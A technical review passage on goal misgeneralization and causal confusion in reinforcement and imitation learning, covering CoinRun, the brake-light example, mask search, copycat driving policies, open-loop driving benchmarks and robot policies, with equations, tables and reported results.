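Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. They counted separately how often an agent reached the end without the coin and how often it died or got stuck, so that lack of skill would not count as pursuit of the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it in the test, and larger shares reduced this further.

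The size of the effect is surprising, because the shortcut still earned almost full reward. The coin is worth 10 points. If an agent that only moves right finds a moved coin by accident 55.5% of the time, as the random program did, its average loss per level is about

10 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.555) ≈ 0.09 points

which is less than 1% of the reward. This was enough, probably because the other 98% of levels reward both rules equally and so give training no reason to prefer the shortcut. With 100,000 levels, 2% also means about 2,000 different examples of a coin in an unusual place.

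Even agents trained without any moved coins missed the coin somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated they would if it were invisible. Agents may already have had a slight tendency to approach coins, which training on the rare levels with moved coins then strengthened.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. The results were different in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was spread over a region around the corner during training, agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner brings an agent close to any cheese nearby, so the shortcut may have reduced its reward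 very little. If so, a few examples that clearly contradict a shortcut are more useful than many that contradict it slightly.

All of these remedies require someone to think of moving the coin or the cheese. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Developers may also be able to produce altered levels without knowing which behaviour to reward in them. The paper *CoinRun* addresses this case with a method called ACE (algorithm for concept extrapolation). Its agent trained on ordinary levels, then continued learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved. The paper reports that this agent learned to go for the coin.

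## The brake light and the previous action in imitation learning

The agents in Pong and CoinRun learned from reward, and the misleading cues came from the games. When an agent learns by copying an expert, misleading cues can come from the expert's actions, because an action often leaves a visible trace in the next observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration, a thought experiment about a car.

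Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings by behavioural cloning. Network A's input images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

An invented example shows how A can do so well in training. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and five stops, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right in 990 of the 1,000 frames. On the road, the light starts off, so a car that follows this rule never brakes.

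### How an action leaves a cue behind

Let A_t be the expert's action at time t, and let Z_t = (X_{t−1}, A_{t−1}) be the observation and action just before it. The causal graph for the example is then:

Z_t → brake light at time t

Z_t → pedestrian at time t → A_t

The driver braked because a pedestrian was in the road, and that previous action turned the brake light on. The same situation led to the present one, in which the pedestrian is still in the road and the driver is still braking. The earlier situation is therefore a confounder, a shared cause that makes the light and the present action correlate even though the light does not cause the action.

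If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would behave as before:

p(A_t | do(light = on)) = p(A_t | do(light = off))

In the recordings, by contrast, the expert brakes far more often when the light is on. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to all such interventions must correctly identify which observed variables cause the expert's action.

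Extra information can make a cloned policy worse. The brake light helps a policy predict the recorded actions, but once the policy controls the car, the light shows only what the policy just did.

A standard statistical test failed to identify the nuisance variable from recordings alone in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once Z_t is known. The researchers gave the policy the car's two state variables, which are true causes, and the previous action, which is not. Before accounting for Z_t, the state variables carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action carried 0.654. Afterwards the figures were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would have ruled out all three as causes. It fails because the car's motion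 is deterministic. The present state follows exactly from the previous state and action, so it adds no information once those are known.

### Adding the previous action to five tasks

To measure the effect, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the observation in five tasks. In MountainCar and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), the action was an extra number in the input. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it appeared as a small white digit in the lower left of the screen. The comparison policies had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but they received random noise in place of the extra number or, in the Atari games, the screen without the digit.

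All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the comparison policies or failed completely. In Pong, the policies given the digit had a lower validation loss than the others but earned less reward, so choosing by validation loss would have selected the worse player.

The researchers planted this cue, so the experiment doesn't show how often such cues occur naturally. One natural case is driving from past frames, which reveal what the driver has just been doing. Another involves real robots that learn by imitation, which usually receive proprioceptive readings along with camera images. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes policies that relied too heavily on these readings and overfitted to the training trajectories. Removing the readings raised the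 average success rate from 0% to 85% in tests with new heights, and from 6% to 64% in tests with new horizontal positions. The robots could do without them because two wide-angle wrist cameras showed everything relevant and the commands specified movements relative to the hand's current position, so the right movement didn't depend on the arm's absolute position.

### Searching for the right mask

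If nobody knows which variables are nuisances, one could train a policy for every possible selection of variables and see which works best. With n variables, that would take 2ⁿ policies, so de Haan and colleagues train one network to represent them all. A mask G has a 1 for each visible variable and a 0 for each hidden one.

1. Draw an observation X and the expert's action A from the recordings.
2. Draw a random mask G in which each variable is visible with probability ½.
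3. Multiply the observation by the mask, and give the network both the result and the mask itself: π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]). The mask tells the network whether a zero is a real value or a hidden one.
4. Adjust the network to predict A more accurately, and repeat.

After training, the network acts as a different policy for each mask. A search then looks for the best one, using trial runs in the environment:

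1. Set a weight w_i to zero for each variable, which makes all masks equally likely.
2. Draw a mask with probability p(G) ∝ exp(w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n).
3. Run the policy π_G for one episode and record the total reward R_G.
4. Fit the weights to all the results so far by linear regression, R_G ≈ b + w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the most probable mask, in which every variable with a positive weight is visible.

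A car that sees the distance to a pedestrian, its own speed and the brake light has three variables, so there are eight masks. The returns below are invented.

| Pedestrian | Speed | Light | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

After one run with each mask, a variable's weight is the average return with it visible minus the average with it hidden. The weight is 55 − 12.5 = 42.5 for the pedestrian, 40 − 27.5 = 12.5 for speed, and 22.5 − 45 = −22.5 for the light. The chosen mask is therefore (1, 1, 0), which hides only the light.

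The weights also affect which mask is used in the next trial. Each variable is visible with probability σ(w_i/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. With τ = 10, the probabilities are 99% for the pedestrian, 78% for speed and 10% for the light, so the next trial has about a 69% chance of using the right mask, which shows the pedestrian and speed and hides the light.

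The regression assumes that showing a variable changes the return by the same amount whatever else is visible. The invented returns violate this assumption, since showing the light lowers the return by 50 points when the other two variables are visible and has no effect when they are hidden. The averages still identify the right mask. The assumption also makes the search much simpler, because with thirty variables the regression fits only 31 numbers instead of evaluating over a billion possible masks separately.

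The other version of the search queries the expert and needs no reward. It runs a mixture of all the masked policies and picks out the situations where they disagree most, as measured by

D(X) = E_G[ KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X)) ]

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and π_mix is the average policy. The expert says what to do in those situations, and the search favours masks whose policies choose the same actions as the expert.

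### What the search achieved and what it needs

In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct mask, and after tens of episodes the reward approached that of the policies without the extra cue. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when that network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The previous action hardly affected GAIL's learning, presumably because the agent trains in the environment, where it encounters the results of repeating its own actions.

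Expert queries also helped in these two tasks, though they closed only part of the gap. DAgger, the usual way to use an expert, queries it for the right action in situations the learned policy reaches by itself. For similar results, DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper, while the search over masks needed only a small number. The expert-query search was ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for instance, a few frames just before the ball arrives may decide a point, so a policy can agree with the expert in nearly every frame and still lose.

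Trial runs did work on the Atari games. A mask over single pixels would be useless there, so another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The search then found policies that performed as well as those trained on compressed screens without the digit in Pong and UpNDown, and better than plain cloning in Enduro. To check the result in Pong, the researchers replaced the numbers that the search had rejected with random values and redrew the screen. The digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

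This approach requires disentangled features, where each number describes one thing. The researchers tested this requirement by rotating MountainCar's three inputs, which turned each into a blend of all three. No mask could then hide the previous action without also hiding part of the car's state. MountainCar deducts a point for every step until the car reaches the top, so scores closer to zero are better.

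| Search | Separate inputs | Blended inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trial episodes | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

A more recent method, Causal-ACT, drops this requirement. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mask search to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed places. Removing them for the test cut an ordinary policy's success rate from 89% to 23%, while Causal-ACT's policy succeeded in 82% of the tests without them.

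Part of the improvement came from training with random masks, since a mask chosen at random already gave 48%, and the search contributed the rest. The paper proves that the expert's decision rule can be learned even when the features influence one another, but this doesn't guarantee that a mask can separate a distracting cube from the red one. The separation may have been easier here because the image features kept their positions, so cubes in different places mostly affected different features.

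Causal-ACT also depends on rewards from trial runs, and those trials have to break the misleading link. With the brake light, a policy that copies its previous action drives badly, which breaks the link. Cubes that never move don't break it, so the search can penalize reliance on them only if some trials move or remove them. There are 153,600 image features, so most masks go untried. Varying the number, position and colour of the irrelevant cubes in the demonstrations worked better still, at 91%, when scenes with few cubes were common. When every scene had six cubes, the figure was only 34%.

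### Hiding whole objects and recording the expert's gaze

Trial runs can be dangerous or expensive, and several later methods avoid them. One is OREO (object-aware regularization), which Park, Seo and colleagues introduced in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021). They first found a naturally occurring case of causal confusion in Pong. A policy cloned from ordinary screens relied on the score display and did poorly whether or not the score was visible, while a policy cloned from screens with the score covered did well in both conditions.

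OREO first trains a network to describe each part of the screen with one of 512 codes. Parts that look alike, such as the paddles, tend to get the same code or similar ones. During cloning, the training program switches off each code with probability ½, which hides everything that shares it. Because this often hides the score, the policy can't depend entirely on it.

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games, with and without the previous action printed on the screen. The table gives averages on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. DropBlock hides random patches of the network's features without regard to objects.

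| Method | Ordinary screen | Previous action printed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 82.0% | 73.2% |
| DropBlock | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| OREO | 114.9% | 105.6% |

OREO's average score was 32.9 points higher than plain cloning's on ordinary screens and 32.4 points higher when the previous action was printed on the screen, so its advantage can't come mainly from ignoring the printed action. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary games also contain misleading cues, such as the score in Pong. But OREO may just reduce overfitting in general, and the averages don't distinguish between these explanations. Results also varied a lot between games. The median score with the printed action rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, and OREO did worse than plain cloning in Asterix and Breakout.

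The same tests cast doubt on how well the mask search works with images. The published code covered only MountainCar, so Park and colleagues rebuilt the method for Atari. The compressed features predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the team also trained them to predict those actions. Even with 100 trial episodes, the rebuilt method did worse than OREO in most of the six games they compared.

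OREO works only with images, and it depends on the cue and the relevant objects receiving different codes. It also treats all objects alike, so it reduces reliance on the score without showing that the score is irrelevant.

Eye tracking can provide that missing information. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. Their training adds a second penalty to the usual cloning loss:

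L = L_BC + λ · L_GP

L_BC is the error in predicting the person's actions. L_GP is the difference between a map of the network's activity over the screen and a map of the person's gaze, and λ sets the weight of L_GP. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

| Average gain over plain cloning | Ordinary screen | Previous action printed |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
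| Both together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Unlike OREO's, GABRIL's gain doubled when the misleading digit appeared. This is good evidence that gaze helps against the digit specifically. The method assumes that changing a nuisance variable would not change where the expert looks. This is plausible for a meaningless digit, but less so for a score display, because players may well look at their score out of interest. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that a person may look at distractions, and that the method doesn't address policies that copy past actions from a sequence of frames.

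### Starting the expert from random states

When an expert takes its first action, there is no previous action to have left a trace. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* to find nuisance features without using a reward or querying the expert. They start each expert run from a randomly chosen state and look at its first moment.

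Suppose the driver starts many runs with a pedestrian at random distances. The distance predicts how the pedestrian looks in the first frame, and it also predicts whether the driver soon brakes. Nothing about the starting situation predicts the brake light in that frame. The method therefore keeps a feature O only if some state variable S passes both parts of this test:

S₁ depends on O₁, and S₁ depends on A_t for some t ≤ H

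Here "depends on" means statistical dependence across the runs, and H is the number of steps within which the expert reacts. The method masks every feature that has no such variable. Random starts matter because ordinary runs might start in ways that link the light to the situation, for example if the driver always started at a crossing with a foot on the brake.

Pfrommer and colleagues make four assumptions:

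- The causal relationships stay the same over time.
- The expert uses only observations that come from the underlying state.
- The expert reacts within H steps.
- The probabilities vary smoothly when someone changes a variable.

They prove that with enough runs the method will not mask a feature that the expert uses, but it may keep features that the expert does not use. For example, a pedestrian's shadow passes both parts of the test because its position depends on where the pedestrian is.

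One experiment used CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and added a square whose colour showed the previous action. The method masked the feature for that square, and the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, the method's policy clearly beat plain cloning but did worse than one trained with the cue covered by hand, probably because the features were not fully disentangled. The method also needs measurements of the starting state and an expert who can perform from unusual starts, which may be hard to arrange in real traffic.

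### Checking a trained reinforcement learning agent

Random masks can also help audit an agent that learned from reward. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) train a second policy with masks alongside the agent being audited. In critical states, where the agent's estimate of future reward is higher than in any state it could move to next, they set individual features to unusual values and let both policies continue for a few steps. The method reports causal confusion if the agent does badly and the second policy does much better with some features hidden.

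The comparison also helps to distinguish a shortcut from a change that has made the task impossible. If the task were impossible, every masked policy should fail too.

In one test, Gajcin and Dusparic trained an agent to drive a taxi on a small grid. The observation included a description of the passenger that usually predicted the destination. They scrambled the destination during training so that the agent would rely on the description. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states and flagged only the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. It did not flag any pick-ups, for which the destination is irrelevant. After they retrained the agent to use the destination when the passenger was on board, ReCCoVER flagged nothing.

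Another agent learned to copy the car in front instead of watching a traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged the state in which the light was red and the car in front drove on. Hiding that car in every state would not fix the problem, because the agent must see it to avoid a collision. The search by de Haan and colleagues uses a single mask for the whole task, so it can't hide the car in only some states.

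ReCCoVER requires separate features that a tester can set at will and a masked policy competent enough for its success to be informative. The experiments covered only four of the 32 possible feature selections for the taxi task and three of 64 for the traffic task, all chosen by hand. The researchers also knew which fault they had created, so the results don't show how well the method finds unexpected ones.

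### When a hidden condition affects the cue

In all the cases so far, the agent could in principle see everything it needed. Sometimes the expert has information that the agent lacks, and a visible cue partly reflects it. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built such a case with a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in a maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing. The imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs, and the wind also affects how hard it is to reach the goal:

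wind → compass ← direction the ant faces → expert's action

wind → success

The compass reading has two causes, the ant's direction and the wind, and no effects. Once a policy takes the reading into account, the two causes become informative about each other, because either could explain an easterly reading. This links the expert's actions to success through the wind, so the link changes when the wind changes.

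The researchers use a rule called the sequential π-backdoor criterion to choose which variables the imitator may use. For each action, the chosen set Z_t must satisfy

A_t ⊥ Y | Z_t

in a version of the causal graph without the arrows that leave A_t. In words, once Z_t is known, the action and the outcome Y have no remaining connection except through the action's own effects. The criterion excludes the compass and keeps position, joint angles and speeds. It needs no trial runs to do so, but someone has to supply the causal graph. To keep the calculation manageable over a thousand steps or more, Tagor and colleagues also assume that influences last only a few steps and that the graph is the same throughout.

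In the other task, a simulated humanoid walked through a maze during earth tremors, which disturbed a vibration sensor. The table gives success rates after the wind or tremors changed. SQIL is a reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the agent's own.

| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
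|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Cloning, all variables | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Cloning, chosen variables | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| SQIL, all variables | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SQIL, chosen variables | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |

The ant results are clear, but in the large humanoid maze even the expert rarely succeeded, and the difference between the two cloning results is within the margin of error. Choosing the right variables was not enough by itself in the longer tasks, where small errors in the cloned policy accumulated until it strayed from anything the expert had shown.

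While the wind kept its training pattern, policies that used the compass earned about as much reward as those that didn't, and sometimes appeared to do better. Trial runs in that wind would therefore give a mask search little evidence for hiding the compass. GAIL had handled the previous action in Hopper by training in the environment. In the ant mazes it trained in the environment under the training wind, and when it used all the variables it never reached the goal in either maze.

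## Driving policies that repeat their last action

In most of the previous-action experiments described above, researchers added the action to the input, but a driving policy can often infer it from other inputs. A few successive camera frames show whether the car is speeding up or slowing down, and therefore what the driver was just doing with the pedals. The car's speed reveals less, but a speed of zero almost always means the driver was not accelerating a moment ago.

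As with the brake light, copying the previous action scores well on recordings because drivers seldom change their actions from one frame to the next. If a driver brakes for 300 frames at a red light and then accelerates, the rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only in the frame when the car sets off. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the observations reveal the earlier ones. On the road, the policy repeats its own last action instead of the expert's, so a car that is braking at a light never sets off.

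The previous action is an artifact here, because the light and the traffic determine whether to go. Past frames and the speed reading reveal that action, but deleting them would also remove information the policy needs. A fast car has to brake earlier than a slow one, and a single image doesn't show how fast the car in front is moving.

### Better predictions and worse driving

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of history in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained networks by behavioural cloning on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. Each network received the view from the car and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the overhead picture also showed where the car had just been.

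| Measure | Without past positions | With past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance driven between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Perplexity here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action. Adding history raised that probability from about 37% to 43% in a typical frame, but the car got only about half as far before the game had to take over because the car was stuck or had stopped for 30 seconds. The result was similar when the overhead picture always had north at the top. The collision figures varied a lot between runs, so they are weaker evidence.

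Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the expert's data. The failure can't be due to ordinary memorization, because the network's predictions improved on recordings it had not seen. Repeating the last action would produce this pattern, but they did not test whether the network was doing that.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) observed cars that stopped and did not move again. Their policies drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, using one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn right". In the training data, a stopped car nearly always remains stopped in the next frame, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They call this the inertia problem. They counted the episodes that failed because the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at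 least eight seconds before time ran out.

The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. Additional recordings of the same kind of driving contain the same correlation and add few examples of the car starting to move. In most conditions, policies trained on 10 hours of driving did better than those trained on 50 or 100.

As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This encourages the network to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a traffic light, and depend less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In moderate traffic it hardly changed (54% and 56%), and some cars still got stuck.

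### Removing the previous action from the representation

Wen and colleagues first checked that cloned policies repeat themselves. They used six simulated robot tasks and hid the velocities, so a policy needed two successive observations to know how the robot was moving. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In the Hopper task, which uses a one-legged robot, the squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Some clones in HalfCheetah, a running task, never began to move.

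Their remedy is to train three networks together. An encoder E turns the recent observations into a list of numbers, e_t, and a decoder F predicts the next action, a_t, from that list. An adversary D tries to recover the previous action, a_{t−1}. The encoder learns to make F's task easy and D's task hard.

Wen and colleagues give D the true next action as well as e_t. If D received only e_t, the encoder would have to remove everything related to the previous action, including much of what predicts the next action, since the two are usually the same. With the next action as an input, D can already predict that the previous action was probably the same, so training penalizes the encoder only for what e_t adds to that prediction.

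For example, when the traffic light turns green, the next action is to accelerate. D can predict that the previous action was different if e_t contains "the car was braking", but not if it contains "the light is green", because the car could be just setting off or could have been accelerating for a while. Training therefore favours an encoder that represents the light.

The full objective is

min over E and F, max over D, of the average of
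L(F(e_t), a_t) + λ · KL(p(e_t) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · L(D(μ_t, a_t), a_{t−1})

L is the prediction error, and λ and α are weights. The first term trains the policy to predict the expert's next action. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder samples its output from a distribution p(e_t) with mean μ_t, and this term penalizes p(e_t) for differing from a standard normal distribution, which discourages the encoder from passing on unnecessary information. The last term trains D to minimize its own error and E to maximize that error.

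The table gives average rewards over five training runs.

| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | With adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

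The method needed no trial runs or further questions to the expert. De Haan and colleagues' mask search used 100 trial runs and scored only 145 in Hopper. The adversary's contribution varied by task. In HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did as well as the full method (1,260). In Hopper, the bottleneck alone scored 473 and the adversary alone 683, so the full gain required both.

Further measurements in Hopper support the explanation. With the adversary alone, e_t predicted the previous action no better than the next action did by itself. The policy had more than ten times the plain clone's error in predicting the expert's next action (0.0095 against 0.0009), but earned over twice the reward.

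To use the method, developers must know in advance that the previous action is the nuisance variable. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant with images, so the experiments do not show that the method would get a camera-guided car moving.

### Planners that score well without cameras

The same cue can make a benchmark misleading. Many researchers have run open-loop tests of driving systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The system receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Its score, called the L2 error, is the average distance between this path and the human driver's. The system never drives the car, so the test doesn't show how copying would affect its driving.

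*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small network could compete on this test using the car's past path and motion, without camera or laser data. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also withheld the past path from its network, because a human driver had produced that path. The network, Ego-MLP, received only a driving command and the "ego status", meaning the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle. The paper compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two prominent camera-based systems.

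| System | Cameras | Ego status | Average L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m |

This is partly because 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues also gave VAD blank images, which left it unable to detect anything, but its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. When they left the images intact and set the speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 m. The blank-image result is better evidence of a shortcut, since any reasonable planner would change its plan if the speed input showed that the car was standing still.

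Another proposed measure is the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road. Ego-MLP did worse on it than UniAD, at 2.93% against 1.59%. But this measure, too, can favour a car that stays still. VAD with its speed set to zero scored 1.23%, better than either, because it planned almost no movement.

One response has been to change the planner so that it processes the scene separately from the car's motion. The planner in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, a 2025 paper, does this, and its errors grew much less than VAD's when the speed input was wrong.

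### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks put less weight on matching the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) collected published results to see which scores predict performance in closed-loop tests, where the system's driving determines what it sees next. L2 error, the distance between the planned path and the human's, had no reliable relationship with closed-loop driving scores across seven systems (rank correlation −0.36). The score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 with them across eight systems.

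NAVSIM leaves out trivial scenes, simulates the planned path for four seconds, and scores it on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. An ego-status network gets 66.4 points out of 100, and DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, gets 93.7. However, a planner plans only once per scene, from a moment in a human's drive, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop.

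Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to the test. Beforehand, they generate images of the same street from places the car might have reached after four seconds. The planner plans again from each of these places, and the results from those nearest to where its first plan ended count most. This tests whether it can recover after leaving the human's path. In the March 2026 ranking, the ego-status network scored 14.1 and DrivoR scored 54.5.

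These figures suggest that the shortcut no longer works, but Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found in *Driving on Memory* that it still does when combined with knowledge of the place. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from earlier drives at the same location. These could indicate a crosswalk or the course of the road, but not the current traffic or the colour of a light. The planner scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 72.9 without cameras or memories. It also came close to the camera-based original on the second version. It even stopped at some red lights. In most of these cases, the car was already braking when the test began, so the planner could infer the stop from the human driver's last action.

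Memories were a much poorer substitute for cameras on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 routes, where the routes are longer and the car's initial motion gives no hint about what to do. But a closed-loop test can still hide what a system relies on. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) tested a car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at a constant speed. On a ten-route subset it scored 48.57, close to UniAD's 53.42 and VAD's 52.37. The benchmark's standard controller often replaced a system's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. Without this replacement, UniAD fell to 19.76, while VAD barely changed, at 52.49.

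The benchmark's comfort score favoured cars that stood still, which matters for the inertia problem. It measured the share of one-second segments with smooth motion, and a stationary car counts as perfectly smooth. Across eight systems, the score's correlation with time spent standing still was 0.97. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the calculation and scored comfort by distance travelled instead, which reduced the correlation to 0.06.

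### Hidden causes of the expert's actions

Successive actions may also resemble each other because something missing from the recordings affected them all. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish two such influences. In their example, airline staff set a profit margin using what they know about seasons and events, which the data omits. The recorded price also includes fluctuating operating costs that the staff did not know about. The recorded action is

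a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + n_t

where π_E is the expert's policy, s_t the state, u_t the expert's private knowledge and n_t the noise that nobody sees. The noise also affects the states. If it lasts for several steps, recent history predicts it, and a cloned policy learns to reproduce the noise along with the expert's decisions.

Their solution uses an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains it with ticket sales. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so someone looking at the raw data may conclude that higher prices cause higher sales. Fuel costs change the price but affect sales only through the price, so we can measure the true effect of price by looking at how sales change when fuel costs change.

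In imitation learning, the instrument is the history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}, where k is long enough for the old noise to have died away. The method estimates π_h(h_t), the best guess at the expert's intended action given the full history h_t. It looks for the policy that satisfies

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

In words, the policy's remaining errors must average zero whatever happened more than k steps ago.

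An invented example shows why this helps. Let s be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose the driver intends to steer by −s. The distance is s = z + n, where z comes from the older history and n from a gust of wind. The gust also turns the wheel, so the recorded steering is a = −s + n. If z and n are independent and each has variance 1, ordinary regression gives a slope of

Cov(a, s) / Var(s) = −1/2

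and the cloned policy corrects only half as hard as the driver intended. Using z as the instrument gives the right answer:

Cov(a, z) / Cov(s, z) = −1

Shao and colleagues train one model to generate the last k steps from the older history, then train the policy on these generated histories. They keep history as an input because past events help the policy infer the expert's private knowledge.

The noise must add to the action, and noise k steps apart must be independent. The older history must still predict the present situation, and it must affect the action only through the history that the policy sees. A larger k makes independence more plausible but weakens the instrument.

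The method earned more reward than the other imitation methods in simulated ticket pricing and in three robot tasks where only the expert knew the target speed. Plain cloning did little better than random in ticket pricing. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method's advantage in ticket pricing over one that ignores the expert's private knowledge nearly disappeared. Researchers generally can't confirm from the data that a chosen k is long enough.

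Shao and colleagues treat the copycat problem as a special case of their framework, which assumes noise that fades after k steps. A gust of wind fits this assumption well. Waiting at a red light fits it less obviously, because the driver keeps braking in response to the light, which is still red.

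## Robot policies that read the task from the camera angle

The driving policies tested in CARLA received a short command such as "turn right" along with the camera image. Newer policies for robot arms, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a whole sentence, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and output the arm's movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned to relate pictures to text, and train it further by behavioural cloning on recorded demonstrations. Many designs add a second network, called the action expert, to turn the first network's features into movements.

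A robot policy is supposed to get its task from the instruction. But if each camera position appears with only one task throughout training, the policy can also identify the task from the image and do well without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues observed this in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, all three were supposed to put a spoon on a towel but consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one dataset in the pool, and the can task occurs only in another.

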